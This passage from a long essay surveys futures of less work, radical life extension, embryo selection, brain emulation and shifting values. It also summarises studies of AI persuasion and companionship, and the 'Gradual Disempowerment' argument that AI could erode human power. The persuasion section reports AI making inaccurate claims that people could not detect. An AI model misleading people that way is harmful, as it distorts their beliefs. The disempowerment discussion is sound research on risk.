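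The women of Marienthal fared differently. Many had lost factory jobs too, but they still had children to look after and households to run on almost nothing, so they kept a daily routine.

### When nobody needs the effort

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that people should welcome the end of paid work. He thinks most jobs put workers under an employer's power, spread rewards unfairly and take over too much of life, and that individuals can do little about this by changing jobs. He is more worried about automation outside the workplace. If machines also make the scientific discoveries and solve the moral problems, people may become spectators of everything that matters.

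Danaher considers two responses. The first is for people to merge with technology to keep up with the machines, but he fears this might preserve the competitive world of work he wants to escape. The second, which he prefers, is a society organised around games and other activities people pursue for their own sake. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then she would not be playing golf. Players can still develop skill, achieve difficult things and make friends, even though nothing outside the game depends on the result. People still devote years to chess, for example, although computers have long played it better than any human.

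Restrepo is less comfortable with this prospect. He writes that work has given people the sense that they would be missed. If half of all workers stopped today, he says, the economy would collapse, but in his AGI world it would hardly be affected. A game can replace the challenge of a job, but it can't give people the sense that they would be missed.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom distinguishes *shallow redundancy*, in which machines do all the paid jobs, from *deep redundancy*, in which they make most other effort unnecessary as well. People who give up their jobs usually imagine filling the time with things like exercise, learning, shopping and raising children. In a technologically mature world, a pill could keep them fit, a device could put knowledge into their heads, and a machine could choose their clothes better than they could. They could still do these things themselves, but it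 would be harder to say why they should.

One of his answers is that much of what makes life good does not require purpose. People could feel intense pleasure, have rich experiences of beauty and truth, and take part in activities they valued for their own sake. Those who wanted purpose could create it by committing to goals that ruled out shortcuts, and people could also give each other purposes. For example, if a friend wants you to make her something with your own hands, no machine can do it for you.

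Relationships and care are probably the most natural source of such purposes. A child may want her father to read to her even if someone else would read better. People also keep promises, honour their dead and carry on traditions, and these acts lose their point if people delegate them. Nobody has to pretend that effort is necessary in these cases, because a particular person's effort is part of the act itself.

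This reply works less well for the parts of care that are meant to produce good results. Suppose a machine would calm a frightened child sooner, detect an illness earlier and never lose its temper. A father who insisted on doing everything himself would be putting his own need for purpose ahead of some of the child's needs. He could leave those parts to the machine and keep the rest, but he would be giving up the kind of necessary work that kept the women of Marienthal going.

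## Changes to lifespan, body and mind

People in a richer society with less work would still grow old, get a random mixture of their parents' genes, and have one brain each, but technology could change all three. Slower ageing could raise life expectancy past the 500-year threshold, genetic selection and editing might raise intelligence beyond the present human range, and computer copies of brains could take humanity past several thresholds at once.

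### The arithmetic of dying

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that adults' risk of death rises exponentially with age. In modern populations it doubles about every eight years. If the risk at 30 is 0.1 percent a year, then

risk at age x = 0.1% × 2^((x − 30) ÷ 8)

which gives about 1.3 percent at 60 and 18 percent at 90.

If medicine halved the risk of dying at every age, a person of 68 would be as likely to die within a year as a person of 60 is now. The same eight-year shift would apply at other ages, so people would live about eight years longer. That is a small gain for halving the death rate, which even a cure for every cancer would not achieve. To extend lifespans to 500 years this way, medicine would have to halve the risk 53 times, making it about nine quadrillion times smaller.

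Slowing the rise works much better than lowering the starting point. The table applies Gompertz's law to people who reach 30.

| Yearly risk of death from age 30 | Average age at death |
|---|---|
| 0.1% at 30, doubling every 8 years (roughly as now) | 75 |
| Half that risk at every age | 83 |
| A tenth of that risk at every age | 102 |
| 0.1% at 30, doubling every 16 years | 106 |
| 0.1% at 30, doubling every 80 years | 250 |
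| 0.1% at 30, doubling every 360 years | 500 |
| 0.1% at every age | 1,030 |

The last row is Bostrom's case of people who keep the mortality of a 20-year-old. They would still die of accidents, violence and infections, a tenth within about 105 years and half within about 700. Bostrom's later life expectancy figure of 1,400 years corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.07 percent. A constant yearly risk of 0.2 percent, which people now reach in their late thirties, would give a life expectancy of 500 years.

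Statisticians usually calculate life expectancy from the death rates of a single year. A society whose death rates stopped rising with age would therefore pass the 500-year threshold immediately, even if nobody in it had lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died at 122, the highest age on record according to *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*. Doctors would notice the change within a few years, because 80-year-olds would be dying no more often than 30-year-olds.

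### Why the gains have slowed

In 1990 the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky predicted that life expectancy would level off at around 85 (88 for women and 82 for men). He recalls in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* that he expected this to happen once 95 percent of people survived past 65 and 80 percent of deaths occurred between 65 and 95.

Olshansky and his colleagues tested the prediction in 2024, using death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries where people live longest. University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* reports that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by an average of only six and a half years. Progress slowed in every place studied except South Korea and Hong Kong, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*.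 Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) reports that the maximum lifespan did not change over the same period.

A gain of six and a half years in life expectancy over 29 years is about 2.2 years per decade. Under Gompertz's law, life expectancy would rise at that rate if the risk of death at every age halved about every 36 years. Doctors were preventing deaths at a respectable rate, but this added little to the length of life.

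A 2025 study by Andrade and colleagues tracked life expectancy by year of birth. In earlier generations, each birth year could expect to live about five and a half months longer than the one before. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast gain is only two and a half to three and a half months, and none of these groups is expected to live to 100 on average (Max Planck Society, *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly*, 2025). According to HealthDay, more than half of the slowdown came from trends in deaths before age five. Rich countries had already prevented most of those deaths, and saving a patient at 85 adds only a few years of life, compared with about eighty for a child saved at birth.

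So part of the slowdown occurs because few early deaths are left to prevent, which does not show that old people have reached a biological limit. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* also gives some reasons for optimism. Life expectancy is still rising in the leading regions of Spain, Italy and Switzerland. In the 1960s, many experts thought life expectancy could rise little further once infectious disease had been brought under control, but better treatment and prevention of heart disease proved them wrong.

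But even if the optimists are right about the next few decades, another revolution of that kind would add years, not centuries. Olshansky has strong evidence that treating one disease after another won't get people to 500, but little evidence about treatments for ageing itself, which nobody has yet given to a whole population. He calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", and thinks research on slowing ageing might break through it. His paper's title describes radical life extension as implausible in the twenty-first century, so his doubt is mainly about timing.

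### Treating ageing itself

Biologists have slowed ageing in animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* reports that silencing one gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan. Researchers have also removed senescent cells, which have stopped working but still send inflammatory signals to their neighbours, and partly reset old cells to a more youthful state. Nobody has shown that any of this makes people live longer. If people responded as well as the worm did, they would live to about 150, far short of 500 years.

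The resetting method, called *partial epigenetic reprogramming*, has reached human trials. Fortune (2026) reported in January that American regulators had cleared a trial by Life Biosciences, which the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair co-founded. Its treatment, ER-100, uses a virus to carry three genes into damaged nerve cells at the back of the eye. The company dosed its first patient in July, according to The Ophthalmologist's *ER-100 Enters Optic Neuropathy Trial* (2026).

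The trial gives a single dose of ER-100 to adults with glaucoma or another disease of the optic nerve, mainly to test whether it is safe, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People With Glaucoma*. University of Georgia's *Longevity Startup Doses First Human in Bid to Reverse Age-Related Sight Loss* reports that the trial has around 18 patients and that ER-100 has restored vision in monkeys. If it works, Life Biosciences says, it would be the first time anyone had rejuvenated cells in a living person. That would be an important result, but because it would concern one kind of cell in a small, accessible organ, we would learn very little from it about how long people could live.

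Rejuvenating a whole body is much harder. Cells that are rejuvenated too far lose their specialised function and can form tumours, while cells that are not rejuvenated enough stay old. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose authors include an expert in cancer cell biology, argues that the body is too closely integrated for anyone to stop ageing throughout it without serious side-effects. Small trials in the eye won't settle whether this is feasible.

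Aubrey de Grey, a longtime advocate of life extension, thinks modest gains in lifespan would lead to much larger ones. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), he recounts a radio debate in which Sinclair suggested that medicine might extend life by only about 30 percent. The bioethicist Leon Kass, who opposes radical life extension, replied that modest successes in science often lead to advances far beyond what anyone expected. De Grey agrees with Kass's point, because a treatment that gave a 60-year-old another twenty healthy years would also give researchers twenty years to produce a better one. The patient might therefore stay ahead of ageing indefinitely.

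Under Gompertz's law, a person's risk of death doubles every eight years as she ages. To keep her risk constant, medicine would have to halve the risk at every age every eight years. At the pace of progress since 1990, halving it takes about 36 years. De Grey's scenario therefore requires progress to be more than four times as fast and never stop. Nothing known in biology rules this out, but the only evidence for it is an analogy with other technologies that improved quickly.

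### Choosing among embryos

Clinics that offer in vitro fertilization (IVF) already test embryos for chromosomal faults and single-gene diseases. *Polygenic* selection goes further. A company adds up thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, into a score for a trait such as height or intelligence, and the parents implant the embryo with the score they like best. The expected gain over an average embryo is

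gain = i × s

where s is the standard deviation of the scores among one couple's embryos, and i is how many standard deviations the best one typically lies above the average. For five embryos i is 1.16, for ten it is 1.54, and for a hundred it is still only 2.51.

Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014) used an s of 7.5 IQ points, which in effect assumes a score that captures all the relevant genetic differences. Selecting from ten embryos would then gain about 11.5 points, according to their table as reported in the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). Real scores capture only some of the differences. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculated that scores based on common variants could never gain more than 9 points from ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, written by a geneticist,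 put the upper bound at 6. Karavani and colleagues, using the scores available in 2019, found an average gain of about 3 points, or 2.5 for the five embryos that a typical IVF cycle produces.

In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, an American startup, announced a model that it said could "optimize" embryos for 14 IQ points. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), 14 points is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos, and the expected gain over an average embryo is 7 points.

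| Source of the estimate | Gain from the best of ten embryos, in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 11.5 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (upper bound) | 9 |
| Nucleus's own claim | about 7 |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* (upper bound) | 6 |
| Karavani and colleagues | about 3 |

The company's figure follows from its reported accuracy. Nucleus says its score accounts for 19 percent of the differences in cognitive ability between siblings. If siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, s is about 4.6 and the gain from ten embryos is about 7. But the reported accuracy is open to doubt. Nucleus tested the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, measuring intelligence with one short reasoning test. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that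 such scores work badly for people unlike those in the data, and that some of the apparent genetic effects reflect social circumstances. Children selected this way are still very young, so nobody has compared the predictions with their adult intelligence.

Parents can buy the service anyway. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reports on companies that sell predictions for thousands of diseases and for traits. One of them, Herasight, scores embryos for height, longevity and IQ. The main professional body for American fertility doctors concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening. An advertising watchdog recommended that the company Nucleus stop implying it could identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. Neither body can ban the practice. Britain is stricter and lets clinics test embryos only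 for serious conditions on an approved list.

Even Shulman and Bostrom's estimate falls far short of the posthuman threshold, which requires a large fraction of people to be two standard deviations above the current human maximum. IQ scores rank people and can't properly be extended that far, so any calculation is crude. If intelligence follows a normal curve, the highest of 8.3 billion people has an IQ of about 195, or 6.3 standard deviations above average. Two more standard deviations make 225, which is 125 points above today's average. At 7 points a generation, reaching it would take 18 generations, or more than 500 years. That assumes that the gains never shrink and that every couple takes part, though only about 3 percent of US births currently involve IVF.

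### Many generations in a dish, and editing

Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They saw much more potential in combining it with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. This would allow *iterated embryo selection*, in which laboratories choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Each round might take six months or less, compared with decades for a human generation. According to the forum page *Iterated embryo selection*, the process could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations in a few years.

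Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has reported a human birth by this method. The children would also be less closely related to the people raising them, and avoiding inbreeding would require using many donors or devoting some of the selection effort to it. Both drawbacks might deter parents.

Editing embryos could add variants that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. He targeted one gene, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants, and researchers often know only that a variant lies near the one that has the effect. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point on average, an embryo would need more than 600 edits to gain 125 points.

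The forum post *Methods for strong human germline engineering* considers several methods plausible within about two decades, including repeated rounds of editing many genes at once. One problem it discusses is that cells grown in a dish may lack the chemical marks on their DNA that an embryo needs to develop normally. The law is also an obstacle, since many countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and the US Congress has blocked clinical trials by stopping regulators from reviewing them.

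For gains of a few IQ points, the open questions are how large the effect is and how soon it will be reliable. It is harder to know whether genetic changes could produce a mind far beyond the human maximum, because geneticists estimate each variant's effect from people with ordinary mixtures of variants. No one has had nearly all the favourable variants at once. Their effects might stop adding together, or the combination might cause illness, long before IQ reached 225.

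### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

*Whole brain emulation* would copy a particular brain into a computer. Bostrom describes three steps. First, a machine slices a preserved brain into thin layers and scans them with microscopes. Next, software reconstructs the network of neurons from the images and adds a model of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, a powerful computer runs the network, connected to a robot body or a virtual world. If people understood neurons poorly, they would need a more detailed scan and more computing power.

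A brain emulation has to do more than imitate a person's behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on a woman's diary. The model might reproduce her style and opinions very well, but if a friend asked about a childhood holiday that the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would answer through the same internal processes as her brain, so it would either have the memory or report that it did not.

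Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of the brains of the tiny worm *C. elegans* and of adult fruit flies. Models based on the fly's wiring correctly predict how some neurons respond during feeding and grooming. In mice, the largest piece of brain reconstructed in detail is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is about the same size, which is 0.00007 percent of a human brain, and researchers fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

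The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. If the cost fell by the same proportion again, the total would be about $52 billion, though human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated in 2023 that checking a map of a mouse brain by hand would cost $7–21 billion, while the images would cost $200–300 million. Zanichelli and colleagues think better software has since made checking about as cheap as imaging for cubic-millimetre pieces. The images of one human brain would still take up more than two zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

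A map of a brain's wiring is not enough to show how its neurons behave. Two connections can look alike under the microscope and still differ in strength, and most maps leave out the molecules that determine a neuron's behavior. Researchers therefore also record living brains, but nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once with enough precision to catch each signal. The best attempts cover about 80 percent of a young zebrafish's brain, too slowly to catch every signal, and about half of the worm's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every cell in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult. They would use small animals to learn how to infer what a neuron does from its structure, and then apply that knowledge to human scans.

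Nobody knows whether that will work, or how much detail is necessary. If hormones, glial cells and individual molecules all matter, the cost estimates above are far too low. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons might be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. The Allen Institute, which had a scientist among the report's contributors, calls human emulation a matter of "when, not if" and places it a few decades away. That confidence goes beyond the evidence, since researchers have yet to produce a fully convincing emulation even of the worm, which has only about 300 neurons. Still, the known obstacles are data, cost and knowledge, which are reasons to expect a long wait but don't prove that human emulation is impossible.

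### From one copy to a trillion

Once a computer could run one emulated person, it could run many. Bostrom estimates that copying an emulation might take minutes or hours, and each copy would have the original's skills from the start. If the number of emulations doubled every hour, one would become more than a trillion after 40 doublings, in less than two days.

Computing power would be the main limit on the number of emulations. On the estimates given earlier, all of today's computers could run between 1,000 and 100,000 emulations. Running a trillion would require 10 million to a billion times more computing power, which would take 18 to 23 years to reach if computing power grew 2.5-fold a year. Energy would also be a problem. If each emulation used 100 watts, about five times as much as a living brain, a trillion of them would use roughly six times as much energy as humanity does now.

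The population could grow from billions to a trillion in decades, or much faster if the computers already existed when the first emulation ran. No biological population could grow that fast. Emulations would also not age, and with backup copies they could survive accidents. One that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would experience 500 years in six months. Bostrom concludes that uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, would almost certainly create a posthuman condition. But that conclusion depends on people choosing to make the copies, and a government could limit copying.

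### A conscious copy and the same person

The population threshold counts persons, so it matters whether emulations would be conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program can't by itself produce a mind, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks a system with the same functional organisation as a conscious brain would also be conscious. He imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. Her behaviour would never change, and he finds it implausible that her experiences could fade while she kept sincerely describing them. Experiments could hardly settle this, because an accurate emulation of a conscious person would say it was conscious whether or not it was.

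Whether the emulation would be the same person as the one in the scanner is a separate question. It would have all her memories, which is a reason to think that she survives even though her brain no longer exists. But the operator could run two copies, which would be two different people and couldn't both be her. Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that what matters in survival is the continuity of memory and character, which both copies would have, rather than identity. Someone who thinks a person is a living body would say that she died in the scanner.

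The answers affect different thresholds. A trillion conscious copies would pass the population threshold even if every copy was a new person and everyone who was scanned had died. For uploading to lengthen the lives of people alive now, the copies would have to be conscious and also be the same people, or at least preserve whatever makes survival worth wanting. If emulations were not conscious, the number of persons would arguably stay the same, but a trillion skilled workers who never aged would still transform the economy. AI systems not modelled on a brain could also run in enormous numbers. They have no original whose survival is in doubt, so the only question is whether they are conscious.

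## Changes to values and to who holds power

People use their current values to judge whether they would welcome a 500-year life or a digital copy of themselves. By the time anyone has the choice, technology may have changed both those values and who gets to choose. These changes could happen without a disaster, while people went on living in familiar-looking towns.

### How technology changes moral beliefs

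Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, describe six ways in which technology changes what people think is good or right. (They are writing about moral beliefs and habits, and take no position on whether the moral truth ever changes.)

- *New options.* Ventilators allowed doctors to keep a body alive after its brain had stopped working. Someone then had to decide whether doctors could do this to preserve organs for donation. Most ethicists concluded that they could, preferably with prior consent, and brain death became a new definition of death.
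- *Changed costs.* Anonymity makes it cheap to insult strangers online. Camera phones make it riskier for a girl in a strict religious community to break its rules, because anyone nearby could record her.
- *New relationships.* Transport and telephones connect people with distant strangers, whom they may come to care about. Robots and chatbots might become companions, which raises the question of what people owe them.
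- *Changed burdens.* Once everyone has a smartphone, colleagues expect a prompt reply. Some countries have responded with laws against out-of-hours email.
- *Changed balance of power.* American car dealers used to pressure customers who couldn't easily compare prices. The sociologist Stephen Barley found that salespeople became more honest once customers could shop by internet and phone.
- *Changed perception.* Ultrasound shows parents a foetus as a separate being, and as a possible patient, before birth.

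Contraception is one of the most widely discussed cases. Sex outside marriage was taboo partly because it could lead to an unwanted pregnancy. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that effective contraception cut that risk from more than 85 percent a year to less than 5 percent. As the risk fell, more people decided that sex outside marriage was worth it, and it became widely accepted, even in countries whose dominant religions still condemn it.

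Even with contraception, a 5 percent annual risk of pregnancy adds up to about 23 percent over five years, and some couples used no contraception at all. The economist Marina Adshade argues that as more unmarried people had sex, more of them had children, and the stigma of having a child outside marriage faded. Few people would have predicted that a technology for preventing births would make some births more respectable.

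Contraception was not the only cause. Over the same decades, women took up paid work, legislators rewrote family law and churches lost influence in many countries, so it is hard to say how much of the change would have happened without it. Danaher and Sætra do not claim that technology determines what people value. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to their paper, adds that a technology's moral effects also depend on the concepts people apply to it, such as "reproductive autonomy".

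### Energy and the plough

The historian Ian Morris makes a much more sweeping claim in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He argues that the way a society captures energy limits how it can organise itself, and that societies whose values suit their organisation tend to outcompete others. Foragers who move around in small bands can't accumulate much or give many orders. Farming societies need people to accept landlords, kings and fixed duties. Industrial economies do best when anyone, including women, can train for any job and trade with strangers in peace. The table shows roughly how he thinks each kind of society has regarded inequality and violence.

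| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political inequality | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Inequality of wealth | Bad | Good | Partly acceptable |
| Inequality between the sexes | Partly acceptable | Good | Bad |
| Violence | Partly acceptable | Partly acceptable | Bad |

If Morris is right, a new energy source or a new kind of worker would probably bring new values, and present-day beliefs about equality are no more permanent than a medieval peasant's belief in kings.

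Morris printed several critics' replies in the same book. The historian Jonathan Spence doubted that such broad measurements could show what people's lives and values were like. The classicist Richard Seaford attacked the idea that each age gets the thought it needs, which he considered itself an ideology. Classical Athens is an awkward case for the theory because its male citizens governed themselves as equals in a farming economy, although they kept slaves and excluded women.

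The philosopher Christine Korsgaard raised a different problem. People hold their values because they think them correct, not because the values suit an energy system, so if they came to believe Morris's explanation, they might find it hard to keep those values.

In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested a much narrower claim by the economist Ester Boserup. She argued that because ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, men in plough societies worked the fields while women worked at home, and people came to see this as natural. Alesina and colleagues found that the descendants of plough societies have less equal attitudes to gender today, and that fewer of their women take part in paid work, politics and business.

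Societies that already confined women to the home might have been more willing to adopt the plough. Alesina and colleagues therefore compared places by whether their soil and climate suited crops that benefit from ploughing, such as wheat, since beliefs about women could not have influenced soil or climate. They still found the link between the plough and gender roles. That result could be misleading if such land affected gender roles other than through the plough.

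They also looked at the children of immigrants to the United States. These people all grew up in the same country, and hardly any of them can have used a plough, yet those whose ancestors used ploughs still held less equal beliefs about men and women. Norms can therefore last for generations after people stop using the technology that produced them. The finding also counts against a strict reading of Morris, because farmers with broadly similar sources of energy ended up with different views about women.

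Attitudes that persist on average can still change suddenly. NYU DRI's *The plough and the veil* (2010) cites a British poster from 1917 that urged women to take up the plough while the men were at war. It also cites the American women who went out to work during the Second World War and permanently changed attitudes to female employment.

### Arguing with a machine

These cases took decades or centuries, and nobody designed the plough to change anyone's mind. AI can address people's beliefs directly.

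*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an unidentified human or AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included world debating champions, who had weeks to prepare and could win £1,000. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed people's views, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

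| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters, coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it produces. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' writing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

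In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7 pence.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

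The experiments show that AI can shift people's opinions, and that most of the shift soon fades, but they didn't measure values. A person can change her mind about a policy without changing what she cares about. Someone who cares about poor tenants might support rent controls after hearing that they help those tenants, and oppose them after hearing the reverse. The experiments also can't show what happens to someone who talks to the same AI system every day for ten years, or who has done so since childhood.

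The effect on power could be more immediate than the effect on values. Campaigns that can pay for the best systems might gain more influence than those that can't. Even if every campaign had the same systems, the companies supplying them could decide which positions the systems argue for. Cheap persuasion might also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. Hackenburg and colleagues consider all of these possible, but their experiments don't show which would matter most.

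### Living with a machine

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied attachment over a longer period. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one AI model that differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user. They made the versions with a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers. Adding it to the model's internal activity made the model warmer and more personal, and subtracting it made the model colder. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

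At first, people found the warm versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet over the month, people with warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better. Across all versions, 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more but like it less, while 45 percent came to want it and like it more. People were most attached to moderately warm versions, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of warmth.

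Everyone in this comparison was using AI, so it can't show what their lives would have been like without AI. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most had been using ChatGPT for practical tasks, not for company. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. Some said they had asked family, friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, which also gave them a reason to talk.

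The effect was small, and participants knew they were giving something up, which may have influenced their answers. A quarter of the one-day group dropped out, compared with a seventh of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues found no improvement in mood or general well-being.

Other evidence is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that users of the chatbot service Character.AI who relied on it more for companionship had lower well-being about a year later, apparently because they spent less time with people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and without random assignment, other causes are hard to rule out. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day randomised trial in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

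A month of attachment to a chatbot falls far short of a change in how people value friendship, but the trials suggest how such a change might begin. People could get used to asking a machine first and then expect less of one another. In Danaher and Sætra's terms, the relationship with the machine would have altered the burdens of human relationships.

### Why institutions serve people

Changes in values would matter less to someone who still had the power to act on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose most of that power slowly, even if no AI system tried to seize it.

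Kulveit and colleagues begin with how economies, states and cultures come to give people roughly what they want. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. The systems also depend on people to do the work, and the researchers think this dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by providing it, and because she earns money by doing useful work herself. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers do about 70 percent of the spending.

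States depend on people in similar ways. A government that taxes wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and fairly content. It also needs soldiers and officials who will obey. The August 1991 coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Cultures depend on people too, since a song or a religion survives only if people keep passing it on.

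AI could weaken each kind of dependence. A company that replaces staff with AI can copy a good AI worker for the cost of the computing, run it day and night, and avoid the taxes and rules that apply to employees. Its rivals must do the same or lose business. Managers then delegate decisions as well as tasks, because checking everything an AI system does would slow them down. Young people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and another reason to use machines.

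If wages collapsed, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less to fear from a strike or an uneducated population. Machines could also write stories, present the news and keep people company, so ideas could spread widely without benefiting their human audience.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose household spending starts at 70 percent of the economy and grows by 2 percent a year while the economy grows by 10 percent. After 30 years, households spend about 80 percent more, but their share of the economy has fallen to about 7 percent. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. The first could lead to the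 second. If land prices kept pace with the economy, a plot would cost nearly ten times as many years of household spending as before.

### How the losses could reinforce one another

If people lose their wages, they can vote for a tax on AI companies, and if politicians ignore them, they can protest. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that using one system to repair another in this way would keep working, because the systems influence each other.

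A company that profits by replacing workers can spend some of its profits on lobbying for rules that let it replace more, and a government that needs the company's taxes has a reason to agree. The company can also pay for messages that make replacing workers seem normal or inevitable, and persuasive AI would make those messages cheaper. People who get their news and much of their companionship from AI systems may find it harder to organise against any of this. Each loss of influence then makes the others harder to reverse, and this can happen without anyone wanting the overall result.

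Making AI systems obedient would not be enough to prevent people from gradually losing power. An AI system that faithfully served a company would pursue the company's interests, including its interest in needing fewer people. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process, and that it could end in human extinction.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

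*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. The criticism is fair, because advanced chips come from a few complex factories that need electricity, transport and political order. If millions of people lost their incomes early on, while power stations and ports still needed human workers, they could disrupt the progress that was disempowering them. But their leverage would be greatest at the beginning, when the danger was hardest to see and many of them were still getting richer. An interruption might also only postpone their loss of influence.

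Weak links, essential tasks that still need people, are another reason for delay. Employers and states will need people as long as such tasks remain, which could be decades.

People can also hold power without being useful. Pensioners produce little for the market, but politicians court them because they vote, and many live on income from property. Norway has stayed a democracy despite drawing enormous revenue from oil since the 1970s. If institutions can outlive the conditions that produced them, as beliefs about women outlived plough farming, voting and property rights might protect people long after their labour is no longer needed.

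But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and many states that became rich from oil without that history are autocracies. Pensioners can rely on workers who expect to grow old themselves, but a society in which hardly anyone worked would have no such group. These examples make it plausible that human influence would last for some time without economic need, but they can't show that it would last for centuries under constant pressure from competitors.

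The owners of AI systems may be an exception to the argument. If the systems do what their owners want, the owners have no reason to give up control, and they could order the systems to warn them before they lost it. But competition might still push them to delegate more than they would like. If they did keep control, most people would have lost power to a small number of owners rather than to machines, and might not notice much difference.

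In a more hopeful version of this reply, everyone would have an AI system that worked for them. It could read proposed laws, negotiate prices, find allies and explain what a company's lobbyists were doing. That would address the problem of organising but not that of bargaining, because a person whose labour nobody needed would still have little to offer or withhold apart from her vote and her property.

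The first steps of the argument are well supported. People get some of their influence from being needed, and AI could make them less needed. The step from less influence to hardly any is much less certain, because it depends on courts, elections and property rights failing at about the same time. Extinction is even more speculative, since even a small share of a very rich economy could keep everyone alive.

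### Reflection, manipulation and drift

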